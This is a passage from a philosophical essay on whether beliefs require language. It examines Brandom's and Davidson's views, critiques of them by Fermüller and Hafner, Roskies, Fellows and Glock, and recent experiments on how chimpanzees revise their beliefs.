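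Sellars's example of John, a tie seller, shows why. Before John had electric lighting, his use of "green" fitted two patterns equally well. He called things green when they were green, and he called things green when they looked green to him. When he called a blue tie green under the new lamp, he broke the first pattern but kept to the second. If we had only regularity to go on, we couldn't say he had made a mistake, because some pattern would always fit everything he had said so far.

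Having a rule in mind wouldn't by itself settle which pattern mattered for John, because he could apply the rule rightly or wrongly. He would need a second rule for applying the first, then a third for applying the second, and so on. Griffin notes that people usually credit this point to Ludwig Wittgenstein, though Lewis Carroll had made it in 1895, in a story about Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't draw the conclusion until Achilles writes down that the conclusion follows from them. It accepts this too, and then wants him to write down that the conclusion follows from the premises together with the new sentence. However many rules Achilles writes down, at some point the tortoise has to draw the conclusion without asking for another.

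Brandom concludes that people must be able to act correctly or incorrectly before they have put any rules into words. He imagines a tribe that beats anyone who tries to enter a certain hut without showing a leaf from a rare tree. Nobody has stated a rule, but the members treat entering without a leaf as wrong, so the leaf works as a licence.

But beating people is also something the tribe does regularly. Suppose it has always beaten people who came without a leaf, and all of them happened to come at night. If someone comes without a leaf at noon, is it correct to beat him? The tribe's past behaviour fits both answers, just as John's fitted two meanings of "green".

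Brandom partly answers this by pointing out that a reward or punishment can itself be a change in someone's standing. The tribe might approve of someone by giving him a leaf, even if he doesn't want to enter the hut. More importantly, Brandom doesn't think we can describe people's treating things as correct without using words like "correct". According to Loeffler, he denies that this sensitivity to norms reduces to dispositions to behave. He therefore doesn't have to find the rule in the tribe's regular behaviour, but his view doesn't explain how a species that had no norms came to have them.

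### What "if" and "not" are for

Ben inferred that the cloth was red from what the shopkeeper said. If the three of them had no word for "if", Carla could reject his conclusion but couldn't say what was wrong with his reasoning. Once they have the word, Ben can say, "If the shopkeeper says it's red, it's red", and Carla can reply that this is false. The word lets Ben state his inference as a claim, which he can defend and Carla can challenge.

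Brandom thinks logical words are for stating how claims are related, a view called logical expressivism. "If" lets people state their inferences, and "not" lets them state which claims rule each other out. On this view, the inferences come before the logical words. "There's lightning, so there will be thunder" is already a good inference, without the hidden premise "If there's lightning, there will be thunder." If every inference needed such a premise, the inference from the enlarged set of premises would need another, and so on without end, as in Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the tortoise.

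Sentences with "if" also separate what people claim from the act of claiming it. When Ana says, "If the cloth is red, it will clash with the sofa", she is working out what would follow from the cloth being red, without committing herself to its being red.

Brandom doesn't have to hold that believers need logical vocabulary, since people can draw inferences and challenge claims before they have words for doing so. Believers need to know that a cloth that is red all over can't be green, but they can show this by objecting when someone says it is both.

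### Raining in Vienna and New York

Brandom has also tried to make the idea mathematically precise. In lectures published in 2008, he proposed representing the content of a sentence by everything incompatible with it. He hoped to use this to prove that the contents of simpler sentences, taken together, determine those of more complex ones, which is his answer to objections like Fodor and Lepore's about brown cows.

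In *Revisiting Brandom's Incompatibility Semantics*, Fermüller and Hafner argue that the proof relies on an assumption that has absurd results. Brandom's rule for "not" is that "not p" is incompatible with a set of claims exactly when that set entails p. A set of claims entails p when everything incompatible with p is also incompatible with the set.

Suppose a language has only two sentences, "It's raining in Vienna" and "It's raining in New York". The two are compatible, so nothing in the language is incompatible with either. Everything incompatible with rain in Vienna is then trivially also incompatible with rain in New York. By Brandom's definition, rain in New York therefore entails rain in Vienna.

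Next, we add "It's not raining in Vienna" and ask whether it is compatible with rain in New York. By the rule for "not", they are incompatible if rain in New York entails rain in Vienna. To find out whether it does, we have to check that everything incompatible with rain in Vienna is also incompatible with rain in New York. But that includes "It's not raining in Vienna", so we would have to answer our original question first.

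Brandom avoids the circularity by requiring that new logical words never change which of the old sentences entail which. "It's raining in New York" entailed "It's raining in Vienna" before we added "not", so it must still do so afterwards, which means that if it's raining in New York, it can't be dry in Vienna. Fermüller and Hafner conclude that we shouldn't accept this result in order to show that simpler contents determine more complex ones.

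A defender of Brandom could answer that the example only works because the language is so small. Suppose we add two sentences, "The sky over Vienna is cloudless" and "The sky over New York is cloudless". Each is incompatible with rain in its own city but compatible with rain in the other. Rain in one city then no longer entails rain in the other, and it can be dry in Vienna while it rains in New York. A holist might even like the result that a sentence has a sensible negation only if it has enough other sentences around it. Still, Fermüller and Hafner want to be able to describe a situation in which only the three sentences about rain are under discussion. It is also strange that what "not" rules out depends on whether anybody can talk about cloudless skies.

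The system is also limited because adding claims to an incoherent set never makes it coherent, so a good inference stays good whatever else we learn. New information can defeat most everyday reasons. A falling barometer reading is a reason to expect a storm, but not if someone is carrying the barometer up a mountain. Fermüller and Hafner report that Brandom and his collaborators have since turned to systems in which new information can make a good inference bad.

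These problems don't undermine scorekeeping itself. Fermüller and Hafner complain that the 2008 system has little to do with scorekeeping, and they suggest a formal game closer to the original idea. One player makes a claim and offers reasons for it, and the other questions them. Suppose the first player claims that Pedro is a mammal because he is a donkey. The second looks for something that would rule out the claim, such as that Pedro is a fish, and the first replies that this would rule out the reason too. If the first player had argued instead that Pedro is a donkey because he is a mammal, the second could suggest that Pedro is a cat. The first would have no reply, because a cat is still a mammal.

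A player defends "if F, then G" in this game by adding F to her reasons and then defending G, as logical expressivism would lead us to expect. Fermüller and Hafner outline a proof that she can always win if and only if her claim follows from her reasons in intuitionistic logic, a logic without the assumption that either a claim or its negation must hold.

### From claims to beliefs

So far the theory has been about what people say, and someone can obviously believe that a cloth is red without telling anybody. Brandom nevertheless thinks that only those who take part in this practice have beliefs in the full sense. His argument runs roughly like this:

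1. A belief can be right or wrong, so a believer must be subject to a standard that she could fail to meet.
2. Merely behaving regularly doesn't make anyone subject to a standard. People make each other subject to standards by treating what they do as correct or incorrect.
3. What a belief says depends on what would be a reason for it, what it would be a reason for, and what it rules out.
4. People can only treat each other as subject to standards of this kind if they make claims and give and ask for reasons.
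5. So only creatures that take part in such a practice have beliefs with this kind of content.

Brandom prefers the view that the ability to think that something is so and the ability to say it develop together, rather than speech coming first. Dummett, by contrast, described judging as a silent version of asserting.

Loeffler notes that Brandom prefers to talk about commitments rather than beliefs. The two differ. Nora is committed to the claim that her coin melts at about 1,085 °C, but if she has never heard the figure, we wouldn't normally say she believes it. Her beliefs are closer to the commitments she acknowledges, in what she says or in how she reasons and acts.

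This makes it harder to see why animals should not count as believers. Brandom accepts that people have unconscious beliefs, which we attribute to them to explain what they do, even when they wouldn't sincerely admit to them. We have the same kind of evidence when a dog runs to the door at six o'clock. Brandom can reply that a person's unconscious beliefs get their content from a language she speaks, and that the dog has no language. But this reply depends on his argument that such content comes from language.

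### Is the practice necessary?

Griffin accepts most of what Brandom says about inference but denies that inference has anything essential to do with language. He points out that Brandom himself describes the practice of giving and asking for reasons as one that *suffices* to give states and sentences their contents. Griffin agrees that it does, but other things may suffice too. He finds that Brandom sometimes acknowledges the difference between a sufficient condition and a necessary one but does nothing to show that the practice is necessary.

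Griffin suspects that part of the explanation is that people confuse what we need in order to attribute a state with what a creature needs in order to be in it. He also mentions an imaginary species that Robert Kirk described in 1967, whose members are ingenious engineers but have no language or society. Suppose one of them builds a bridge, notices that a beam is bending, and replaces it with a thicker one before she crosses. Nobody has ever challenged her or kept score of her commitments, but she seems to believe, for a reason, that the bridge would have collapsed.

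Brandom's best reply would be to ask what standard she is subject to. If she crosses and the bridge falls, she has failed to get what she wanted, but a guided missile that misses an aircraft has failed too. Brandom says missiles, steam-engine governors and hunting animals are "directed at" things in a practical sense, because they adjust what they do in response to the results. He reserves "discursive intentionality" for creatures that can make claims.

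But the engineer seems to be doing more than a missile does. She could use what she learned about the beam to choose wood for a roof, or change her mind about it when she found that the wood was wet. A standard of correctness could also come from other sources. The philosopher Ruth Millikan thinks that a state's function is whatever states of its kind did in the past that explains why they have persisted. A heart that stops beating has failed to do what hearts are for, even if nobody has ever treated it as a failure. On a theory like hers, an inner state could be mistaken without anyone to correct it.

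Brandom describes Millikan's approach and his own as examples of the two main kinds of theory in this area. He can fairly say that a heart isn't answerable to reasons, so a failure of function isn't enough for a false belief. But a solitary engineer could get a standard from her evolutionary history and a set of inferences from the way she thinks, which are the two things he is looking for. As long as that is possible, the second and fourth steps of his argument are in doubt.

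It is also doubtful that claims need sentences. Griffin describes a game of hide-and-seek in which one child hides, a second looks for her, and a third points to where she is. The third child has told the second something. He even seems to have taken on a commitment, since the others may well complain if he points to the wrong place. Brandom could accept pointing as a simple move in the game of giving and asking for reasons, but a child who could only point would find it hard to give a reason or ask for one.

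### Does keeping score already require thought?

To keep the score described above, Ben seems to need quite sophisticated beliefs, such as the belief that Ana is committed to the cloth's being red. If he needs those beliefs before he can keep score, he can't get his first beliefs by keeping score, which is a problem for the view that beliefs depend on scorekeeping.

The hut example is meant to show that people can treat someone as having done wrong without thinking that anyone has done wrong. A member of the tribe does this when he hits someone for entering without a leaf. In the same way, Ben could treat Ana as committed to the claim that the cloth is red by frowning if she later called it green, and treat her as entitled to that claim by picking out a red thread to match the cloth. Scorekeeping, in Brandom's account, therefore starts as a practical skill.

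This answers the charge that the theory is circular, at least for very simple scores. It is harder to apply to the disagreement between Ana and Carla. Everyone can see a leaf, but Ben has to track two invisible things, Ana's commitment and Carla's, and treat the same remark differently depending on who makes it. Griffin points out that social animals living in hierarchies already keep score in one sense, because they have to track each other's status. That makes it easier to believe that our ancestors could have kept score before they could talk. But it also helps Griffin's side, because the more scorekeeping animals can do without language, the less reason there is to think that only speakers have beliefs.

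### Are dogs excluded by definition?

Griffin also objects to how Brandom uses the term "discursive intentionality". It sounds like a name for the special abilities of creatures that can talk about their beliefs and desires, but Griffin argues that Brandom then uses it for having beliefs and desires at all. If so, the claim that only speakers have discursive intentionality changes from nearly trivial to very controversial, without any argument to support the change.

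Brandom's more recent account is less open to this charge. In it, he writes that a dog believes its master is home, and that this belief differs from the belief that its master is about to feed it. He denies only that the dog has the concepts MASTER and HOME, because it doesn't grasp most of the implications and contrasts that go with them. He could also defend this distinction by pointing out that Ana can explain why she thinks the cloth is red and can reconsider when she hears about the shopkeeper's eyesight.

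But then not every believer has to play the game. The dog's belief is also a problem for the first two steps of Brandom's argument. If its master is still at work, the dog is wrong about where he is, even if no other dog treats it as wrong. Brandom might explain the mistake as a practical failure, like going to the door and finding nobody there. In that case, a creature can be wrong about the world without taking part in a social practice, and Brandom needs the practice only to explain how beliefs come to have contents as fine-grained as ours.

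## Must a believer have a language and know what a belief is?

Brandom came to accept that a dog can believe its master is home, but Davidson never did. Before he published "Rational Animals", Davidson had given at least ten talks under the title "Why Animals Can't Think". He admitted that the title was tendentious. His arguments were about creatures without language, and it was a further assumption that only humans have language. He also saw no reason to be less kind to creatures that can't think.

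In *Pensamento e fala*, a 2013 Portuguese translation of his 1975 paper "Thought and Talk", Davidson claimed that a creature can't have thoughts unless it can interpret what someone else says. The creature and the speaker needn't share a language, since a Spaniard and an Italian may understand each other. Davidson didn't hold the stronger views that thinking is silent speech or that nobody can have a thought they lack the words for. He also didn't think that language came first, and he held that we can't fully explain either language or thought in terms of the other.

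### What exactly does the dog believe?

Davidson's first argument starts from his question whether Malcolm's dog thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, which happens to be the oak. If Nora kicks the oak, she kicks the oldest tree in sight, but she can believe something of it under one description and not the other. Philosophers call this feature of belief reports semantic opacity. Davidson doubted that we are attributing propositional attitudes at all if we use the word "believes" without it. His argument about the dog then runs roughly like this:

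1. If the dog believes that the cat went up the oak, this must be different from believing that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight.
2. The two beliefs can differ only if something about the dog makes one report right and the other wrong.
3. Nothing about a creature without language could do this.
4. So the dog doesn't believe that the cat went up the oak.

Premise 3 is doubtful. We can already say that the dog doesn't believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, because dogs have no idea how old trees are. We could also test how the dog does think of the oak. Suppose it can recognise the tree by its smell and by its place next to the gate. If we transferred the smell to another tree and watched where the dog went the next day, we might learn which of the two mattered to it. This wouldn't give us an English phrase that captures how the dog thinks of the tree, but it would separate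 two ways of thinking of the same tree.

"Thought and Talk" contains another reason for doubt. We explain an action by a belief and a desire together, so a different pair could always explain it equally well. The dog may be barking because it wants the cat and thinks the cat is up there, or because it thinks a squirrel is there and wants to frighten it off. A speaker could tell us which it is, but interpreting speech raises the same problem. As Ellis explains in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson held that people accept a sentence as true partly because of what they mean by it and partly because of what they believe. An interpreter who knows neither can only make progress by assuming that the speaker mostly agrees with her. Someone watching the dog can similarly begin by assuming that it wants what dogs usually want.

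In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies objects to the form of the argument. Even if beliefs and sentences both have definite contents, it doesn't follow that a creature needs sentences to have beliefs, because something else might have definite contents too. Fodor's inner language of thought is one candidate. If the dog has one inner symbol for the tree by the gate and another for the tree with that smell, it can believe something of the tree under one symbol but not the other, without understanding anything people say.

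Fodor's suggestion is enough to undermine premise 3, although it leaves open whether dogs have such symbols and what would make one stand for a tree. It is less useful against Davidson's main argument, on which a believer must know what a belief is. A dog with a symbol for trees may have no symbol for beliefs, in which case Fodor would still count it as a believer but Davidson wouldn't.

Davidson thought that these considerations, together with the argument that each belief needs many others, suggest only that "there probably can't be much thought without language". He also granted that we successfully explain what dogs and frogs do by attributing beliefs to them, and that we often have no better explanation. But someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might have no better explanation of a missile's movements than that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane. They would be justified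 in thinking so, but wrong. The missile moves as it does because the people who built it wanted to destroy aeroplanes. That explanation doesn't apply to dogs, since nobody built them, so Davidson needed to find something else that thought requires and that only language can provide.

### Surprise

He proposed that it was the concept of belief. Roskies calls the resulting argument his Master Argument:

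1. Anyone who has any propositional attitude has beliefs.
2. Anyone who has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. Anyone who has the concept of belief has a language.
4. So anyone who has any propositional attitude has a language.

Premise 1 is probably true. Davidson points out that even to wonder whether a gun is loaded, a person must believe certain things, such as that a gun is a weapon.

Malcolm would have rejected premise 2. He thought the dog could believe that the cat was up the oak but couldn't "have the thought" that it was, because this would require being aware of its own awareness. Only language, he thought, makes such awareness possible. Davidson agreed that this awareness requires language, but thought that believing requires the awareness too.

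To support premise 2, Davidson imagines believing that there is a coin in his pocket. He empties the pocket, finds no coin and is surprised. Surprise differs from being startled, since a loud bang might startle someone who had no expectations. To be surprised, he must notice a contrast between his earlier belief and his present one, and so come to believe that the earlier one was false. That is a belief about a belief, which requires the concept of belief. Davidson thought that anyone with the stock of beliefs needed to have any belief at all must be open to such surprises.

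Someone who believes there is a coin in his pocket could plausibly change his mind on finding the pocket empty, but he could do so without judging that he used to believe something false. He might stop believing that the coin is there and try his other pocket, thinking only about coins and pockets.

The philosopher Donald Weiss imagined Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet who hatches alone on Earth, never meets another creature and has no language. One day Arthur heats an unfamiliar metal in his fire but still can't hammer it into shape. He tries again, more slowly, and fails again. He paces, sits down and stares straight ahead for fifteen minutes. Then he leaps up, piles a lot of wood on the fire and heats the metal again. This time he succeeds, and he cooks himself a meal.

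Weiss thought this was strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson thought that Weiss's description begged the question, but he agreed that Arthur must have reflective thoughts if he was surprised. A simpler description is that Arthur expected the fire to soften the metal, found that it didn't, and worked out that this metal needed a hotter fire. These thoughts are all about metal and fire. If this is what happened, Arthur corrected a belief without thinking about any belief, and premise 2 is false.

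Davidson could reply that we can't assume Arthur expected anything, since that is the point in dispute. But then we also can't say that he was surprised until we have decided whether he has beliefs, so we can't use surprise as an independent test of what belief requires.

### The octopus and the idea of error

In "What Thought Requires", Davidson gave what seems a better argument for premise 2. It starts from the fact that animals can be extremely good at telling things apart without thinking. For example, a fly evades the swatter with the help of halteres, small organs that work as gyroscopes, and it reacts to what it sees far too quickly to be thinking about it.

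Suppose we train an octopus to choose a W, and one day it chooses a V. We would call this a mistake, but the octopus may have sorted correctly by its own standard, even though it got no food. Some pattern fits everything it has done so far, including choosing the V, as with John the tie seller's use of "green". Davidson concluded that we can speak of a real error, and so of a concept, only if the creature can recognise that it may be wrong.

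Requiring a believer to have a language and know what a belief is gives a plausible result for some creatures. The hammer orchid has a lip that resembles a female wasp, and male wasps try to mate with it. *Donald Davidson*, a teaching handout by Murphy, argues that the wasp has no mistaken belief about the orchid because it has no belief at all and "just does what it does". A man who took a plant for a woman could be mistaken, because he could instead have known that it was a plant, or been too drunk to care.

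The octopus argument makes it plausible that a belief must be capable of being wrong. Premise 2 is much stronger, because it requires the believer to have the idea of being wrong. On a theory like Millikan's, an inner state can fail to do what states of its kind are for, so a creature could be wrong without having that idea. Davidson would answer that such theories rely on *our* way of classifying the creature's successes and failures.

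This answer causes trouble for Davidson too. If any behaviour fits some rule or other, so does that of a person who chooses the V and then says "Oh, I was wrong". Her remark also fits many rules, so something has to make it a remark about error. He thought that this requires other people.

### From the concept of belief to language

To have the concept of belief, someone needs the idea that things are a certain way, whatever anyone thinks. Davidson argued that conversation is enough to show that a person has this idea. If Nora says that the last bus has gone and her flatmate says that it hasn't, they must be thinking of the same bus and understand that one of them is wrong. But premise 3 requires language to be the *only* way to get the idea, and Davidson wrote of this claim, "I confess I do not know how to show this."

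In "Thought and Talk", Davidson tried to show how the concept of belief is connected with interpreting speech. Suppose a stranger says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, and then says it when a cat runs past. An interpreter could decide that the word also applies to cats, or that it means "rabbit" and he mistook the cat for one. In the second case, she uses the concept of belief to explain the difference between what he accepts as true and what is true. Ellis reports that Davidson thought we come to understand belief "just in this connection", and that "Error is what gives belief its point".

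This is a reason to think that an interpreter of speech needs the concept of belief. Premise 3 is the reverse claim, that whoever has the concept of belief must have a language. People also have other uses for the concept. Anyone who watches a man search the wrong cupboard for his hat can explain the search by a false belief, even if the man says nothing.

Davidson regularly investigated what belief is by asking how someone could interpret a complete stranger. Ellis's more general complaint is that very little in Davidson's work explains why this should tell us about belief. Davidson at first said that understanding other people's speech always involves this kind of interpretation, but he later gave that up. Ellis claims that Davidson's arguments about interpretation presuppose his view of the mind, not that the view is false.

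### Two people and a lion

In place of a proof, Davidson offered an analogy. If he were bolted to the ground, he could tell the direction of many objects but not their distance. To find it, he would need a second line to the object from another place. He thought that a second creature reacting to the same object similarly gives us the idea of an object that is there whatever either of us thinks, and he called this triangulation.

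A surveyor can triangulate alone by sighting an object from two places. Suppose a tree lies at 45 degrees to her path. If she walks 100 metres and the tree is now at right angles to the path, it is 100 metres away. A solitary animal that can move can also look at something again from another place, or touch what it has seen. Davidson could answer that two sightings are only useful to someone who already takes them to be sightings of the same tree, and so already has the idea of a lasting object. But Roskies points out that Davidson's own version of triangulation has a similar problem, because before I can use someone else's reactions to learn that there is a world outside my mind, I must already see that person as part of that world.

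Davidson later described triangulation in more detail, with an example meant to help explain what a thought is about and how it can be mistaken. Two people each hide behind a tree when they see a lion, and each can see the other hide. If this happens often enough, one of them will hide when the other does, even if she hasn't seen the lion. Then one day, in poor light, one of them reacts to a lion as he usually reacts to a gazelle.

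The first problem is with the philosopher Tyler Burge's proposal that a perceptual belief is about whatever normally causes it. A belief about a lion has a chain of normal causes, because light travels from the lion to the eye and stimulates nerves there. We therefore need a reason to say that the belief is about the lion rather than the light or the nerves. A second observer gives us one, because different light reaches each observer and stimulates different nerves, so the nearest cause they share is the lion.

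Triangulation doesn't always give the right answer. If two people watch a lion on the same television, the nearest cause they share is the picture on the screen, yet they may well be thinking about the lion. Davidson claimed only that triangulation "will tend to" pick out the right content, and only for creatures that already have a network of concepts. He also thought the two creatures must be very alike, since each has to find the other's reactions to lions similar.

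The example is less helpful with mistakes, because if one person hides and the other doesn't, that difference alone doesn't make either reaction an error. Davidson made much the same point about Saul Kripke's account of following rules, on which a learner makes a mistake if she applies a word where her teacher wouldn't. A girl who calls a bull a cow may be misapplying the concept COW, or she may be correctly applying a concept that covers both bulls and cows. To find out which, we need to hear more from her, such as whether she expects the animal to have an udder. Davidson thought that someone fully masters the difference between truth and error only when she can explain errors, with remarks like "I thought it was an oasis".

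Remarks like this do require language, but adding them to the example would assume the language that Davidson needed to show was necessary. The two people hiding from the lion don't say anything, and Roskies sees no reason why triangulation requires speech rather than gestures or some other joint activity. Davidson himself said that the conditions in the example are necessary for having concepts but "certainly not sufficient".

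### Three readings of "the concept of belief"

So far we have taken "the concept of belief" to mean the same thing throughout the Master Argument. Roskies thinks the argument is persuasive only because people give the phrase a weak meaning in premise 2 and a strong one in premise 3. She distinguishes three readings:

| Reading | What it takes to have the concept of belief | Roskies on premise 2: do believers need it? | Roskies on premise 3: does it need language? |
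|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Understanding that others can misrepresent the world, and when they will | No, if children acquire it only at about four | No, if infants already have it |
| Intermediate | Attributing representational mental states to oneself and others | Davidson gives no good reason to think so | Probably not, though the evidence is less clear |
| Minimal | Understanding that the world may differ from how one takes it to be | Plausible | No |

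Psychologists test whether a child has the concept of belief, on the robust reading, by asking whether she can predict what someone with a false belief will do. Most long thought that children can't do this until they are about four. But a two-year-old can say "I think the ball is under the bed", and hardly anyone would deny that she believes it. Some psychologists argue that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk. If so, premise 3 is false, because infants have the concept without a language. Otherwise premise 2 is false, because the two-year-old has a belief without the concept.

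Premise 2 looks much more plausible on the minimal reading, but Roskies thinks premise 3 is false on that reading because infants and monkeys look longer at events they didn't expect. The conclusion doesn't follow if we use the minimal reading in premise 2 and the robust one in premise 3, because the premises are then about different things, even though both may look true.

Roskies is right that the argument fails, but her case against the minimal reading is too quick. In her account, an infant compares what it expected with what it sees, and trusts what it sees. A security camera can do something similar by comparing each new picture with a stored one and raising an alarm when they differ, without judging the stored picture to be false. Davidson could therefore say that the infant detects a mismatch but isn't surprised in his sense. But he would then have to insist that surprise involves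 judging one's earlier belief to be false, and we have found no good reason to think that every believer can make such judgements.

On the intermediate reading, a believer must be able to think of herself as a believer. But as Roskies says, someone who believes something about her beliefs must already be able to believe things. This doesn't refute Davidson, because he could say that the two abilities come together, as he and Sellars both say about concepts. He would still need to explain why the simpler ability, to believe things, can't exist alone.

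### Another route to the same conclusion

Fellows (2000), in *Animal Belief*, also found Davidson's argument wanting, but agreed with him that animals without language have no beliefs. His own argument goes like this:

1. Anyone who has beliefs can tell true beliefs from false ones, and can tell a change in their beliefs from a change in the world.
2. Nobody can do this without fixing on particular beliefs and thinking counterfactually, that is, about how things would have been if something had been different.
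3. Both of these require language.
4. So creatures without language have no beliefs.

Suppose a dog digs for a bone by the fence and finds nothing. Perhaps another dog has taken the bone, in which case the world has changed. Or perhaps there was never a bone there, and the dog was wrong. The dog could more easily tell which if it could think that, if the bone had been there, the soil would still smell of it. Someone might reasonably doubt that a creature could think this without language. The dog could perhaps picture a bone under the soil, but nothing in the picture would indicate that it shows how things would have been rather than how they are.

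This improves on the argument from surprise because it identifies a particular kind of thinking that might require sentences. The dog might still manage without that kind of thinking. It could sniff around for other dogs in one case and dig a little further along the fence in the other, having learned what usually works in each.

Fellows's first premise has the same weakness as Davidson's second. A small child who opens the biscuit tin and finds it empty may have no idea whether someone has eaten the biscuits or there never were any. She may not even understand the question. It would be strange to conclude that she hadn't believed there were biscuits in the tin.

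### Simple thoughts

In *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, Glock calls the view that creatures without language have no thoughts "lingualism". He contrasts it with "mentalism", the view that animals' thoughts differ from ours only in degree, because animals perceive different things. Glock's own view is between the two. He finds the argument that belief requires the concept of belief unconvincing, but thinks we can learn a good deal about which thoughts require language from Davidson's points about fine-grained content, concepts and networks. None of them rules out simple thoughts in animals.

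Wittgenstein gave an example of a thought that isn't simple in this way. He said a dog can expect its master to beat it, but not to beat it tomorrow. We can explain the difference without denying that the dog has beliefs. It can cower when its master picks up a stick, but it is hard to think of anything it could do today that would show it expects a beating tomorrow, and it has no calendar or words to pick out the day. The same goes for beliefs about what other people believe about one's beliefs, and probably for most beliefs about Napoleon.

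Davidson asked for far more than this. In "What Thought Requires", he considered a language with only names, predicates and words such as "and" and "not". Suppose it has names for Ann, Ben, Carl and Dora and the same three predicates as before. We can list the circumstances in which each of the twelve simple sentences is true, treating each sentence as a whole, and then use the meanings of "and" and "not" to work out when the other sentences are true. We never have to say that "Ann" stands for anybody. We need to connect the language's words with objects only when it has pronouns and words like "someone", as in "someone is tired, and she is hungry too". Davidson concluded that a creature without the resources for such sentences doesn't have even the beginnings of thought.

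But the fact that *we* could describe the language without mentioning Ann doesn't show that its speakers never think about her. If they could apply all three predicates to a newcomer such as Eve at once, we would still have good reason to say that their names stand for individuals.

Only the first premise of the Master Argument, then, holds as Davidson stated it. He was right that a believer must be able to be wrong, but he gave no good reason to think that she must know what being wrong is. Premise 3 may be true of the robust concept of belief. If it is, creatures without language can't have that concept, but they may still have beliefs about cats and trees.

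Glock grants Davidson that it is awkward to describe these beliefs in our words. When we say the dog believes that the cat went up the oak, we use words whose conceptual connections go well beyond anything the dog can do. Davidson thought that such explanations are "far stronger than the observed behavior requires", and that we can go on using them as long as we don't conclude that the dog has beliefs. But a description that is too precise can still describe something real. A rough plank has a length, even if we give it to a thousandth of a millimetre, which is far too precise for a rough plank.

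## What do chimpanzees, infants and people without language show?

Davidson's case against animal belief rests on the premises that a believer must have the concept of belief and that nobody can have that concept without a language. Experiments can help us judge both. If chimpanzees change their minds for good reasons but show little grasp of what a belief is, the first premise looks doubtful. If infants who can't yet talk understand that other people can be mistaken, the second is false.

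### Apples, stones and leaves

Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues found in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025) that chimpanzees selectively change their minds about where food is. The researchers ran five experiments at the Ngamba Island Chimpanzee Sanctuary in Uganda. Between 15 and 23 chimpanzees took part in each, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*.

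In the first two experiments, someone hid food in one of two places. Each chimpanzee received a clue about one place and chose, then received a clue about the other and chose again. According to ScienceAlert, seeing the food, for example through a clear panel, was a strong clue, while hearing something rattle in the box or seeing a few crumbs was a weak one. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, a 2026 conference abstract about this research, reports 15 animals. The chimpanzees were much more likely to switch when the weak clue came first.

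These choices matched a formal model of rational belief revision. According to Engelmann (2025), who co-wrote the study, the model predicts that an animal should give up its first belief if the new evidence is stronger than the old, and otherwise keep it. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, gives the same prediction. Suppose the odds are even at the start, seeing food in a box multiplies the odds that it is there by ten, and hearing a rattle multiplies them by three. A chimpanzee that hears the left-hand box rattle should put the odds at 3 to 1 in favour of that box. If it then sees food in the right-hand box, the odds become 10 to 3 in favour of the right-hand box, and it should switch. If it sees the food first, the odds start at 10 to 1 in favour of the right-hand box. Hearing the left-hand box rattle lowers them to 10 to 3, so it should still choose the right-hand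 box.

An animal could behave like this without weighing the clues, for instance by going wherever it has seen food and ignoring rattles. The third experiment tested for this by showing the chimpanzees three boxes, one with a strong clue, one with a weak clue and one with none. The experimenters removed the box with the strong clue before the chimpanzees could choose. Most of them then chose the box with the weak clue, so they had registered that clue even though a better one was present.

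The fourth experiment tested whether chimpanzees simply add up clues. They received strong evidence for one box and weak evidence for the other, then a second weak clue for the box with weaker evidence. Some heard the same rattle again, which is hardly better evidence than hearing it once. Others heard another piece of food drop into the box, which made them more likely to switch. This is the least convincing of the five results, because they may have switched in the hope of a bigger meal.

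The fifth experiment gave chimpanzees evidence about the evidence they had already used. In one version, a chimpanzee chose a box after seeing what looked like food through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed a screen that either had a picture of an apple glued to it or was clear. In the other version, the chimpanzee chose a box because it had rattled, and the experimenter then revealed either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which couldn't have. The conference abstract reports that the 22 chimpanzees switched boxes more often after the picture or the stone than after the clear screen or the leaf, and that it made no difference whether they had seen or heard the clue. Engelmann told 404 Media that no one had really believed the chimpanzees would do this.

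Each experiment counts against a different simple rule:

| Rule a chimpanzee might follow | What it would then do | What the chimpanzees did |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the first choice | Stay, whichever clue came first | Switched more often when the second clue was stronger |
| Follow the latest clue | Switch, whichever clue came first | Stayed more often when the second clue was weaker |
| Notice only the strongest clue | Choose at random once that box had gone | Mostly chose the box with the weak clue |
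| Add up all the clues | Treat a repeated rattle like a new sound | Switched more often after a new sound |
| Avoid a box if something inedible comes out of it | Switch after a leaf as readily as after a stone | Switched more often after a stone |

### Are they thinking about boxes or about beliefs?

Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees evaluate evidence "metacognitively", meaning they think about their own thinking. In Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence*, Cathal O'Madagain, a cognitive scientist who wasn't involved in the research, says the fifth experiment shows a kind of rationality that the first two don't, because in it the animals had to keep track of their original information.

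They did have to keep track of it, but they may have done so without thinking about their own minds. A chimpanzee might know that both food and stones rattle in a box. When it sees the stone, it can work out that the noise was no sign of food, since the stone would have rattled wherever the food was. The rattle then no longer triples the odds. These thoughts are all about stones, noises and food, just as the superdog Arthur's may all have been about metal and fire. So the experiment is strong evidence that chimpanzees respond to reasons, and weaker evidence that they know what a belief is.

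It is also evidence that a creature without language can have a network of connected states. To react differently to the stone and the leaf, a chimpanzee has to use something it knows about how each sounds to work out where the food is. This is consistent with belief holism, which says that a belief needs connections of this kind. It counts only against the view that such connections depend on language.

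Davidson also required a believer to recognise that it may be wrong. Jones and Call (2024) tried to test this directly in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*. Chimpanzees chose one of two cups, and the experimenter then offered them a smaller but certain reward in place of whatever was in the chosen cup. They were more likely to accept the offer if they hadn't seen where the food went. When they were given information about the other cup, they adjusted their choice accordingly, as we would expect of someone who reasons "it's in one or the other, and it isn't in that one".

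The title claims a little more than this shows, because an animal that only keeps track of odds would do the same. Suppose the hidden piece of food is worth four units to the animal and the certain piece is worth three. If it saw the food go into its cup, the cup is worth four, so it should refuse to swap it for the certain piece. If it is guessing between two cups, its cup is worth only two on average, so it should accept. The animal has to be less confident when it is guessing, but it needn't think that its guess might be false.

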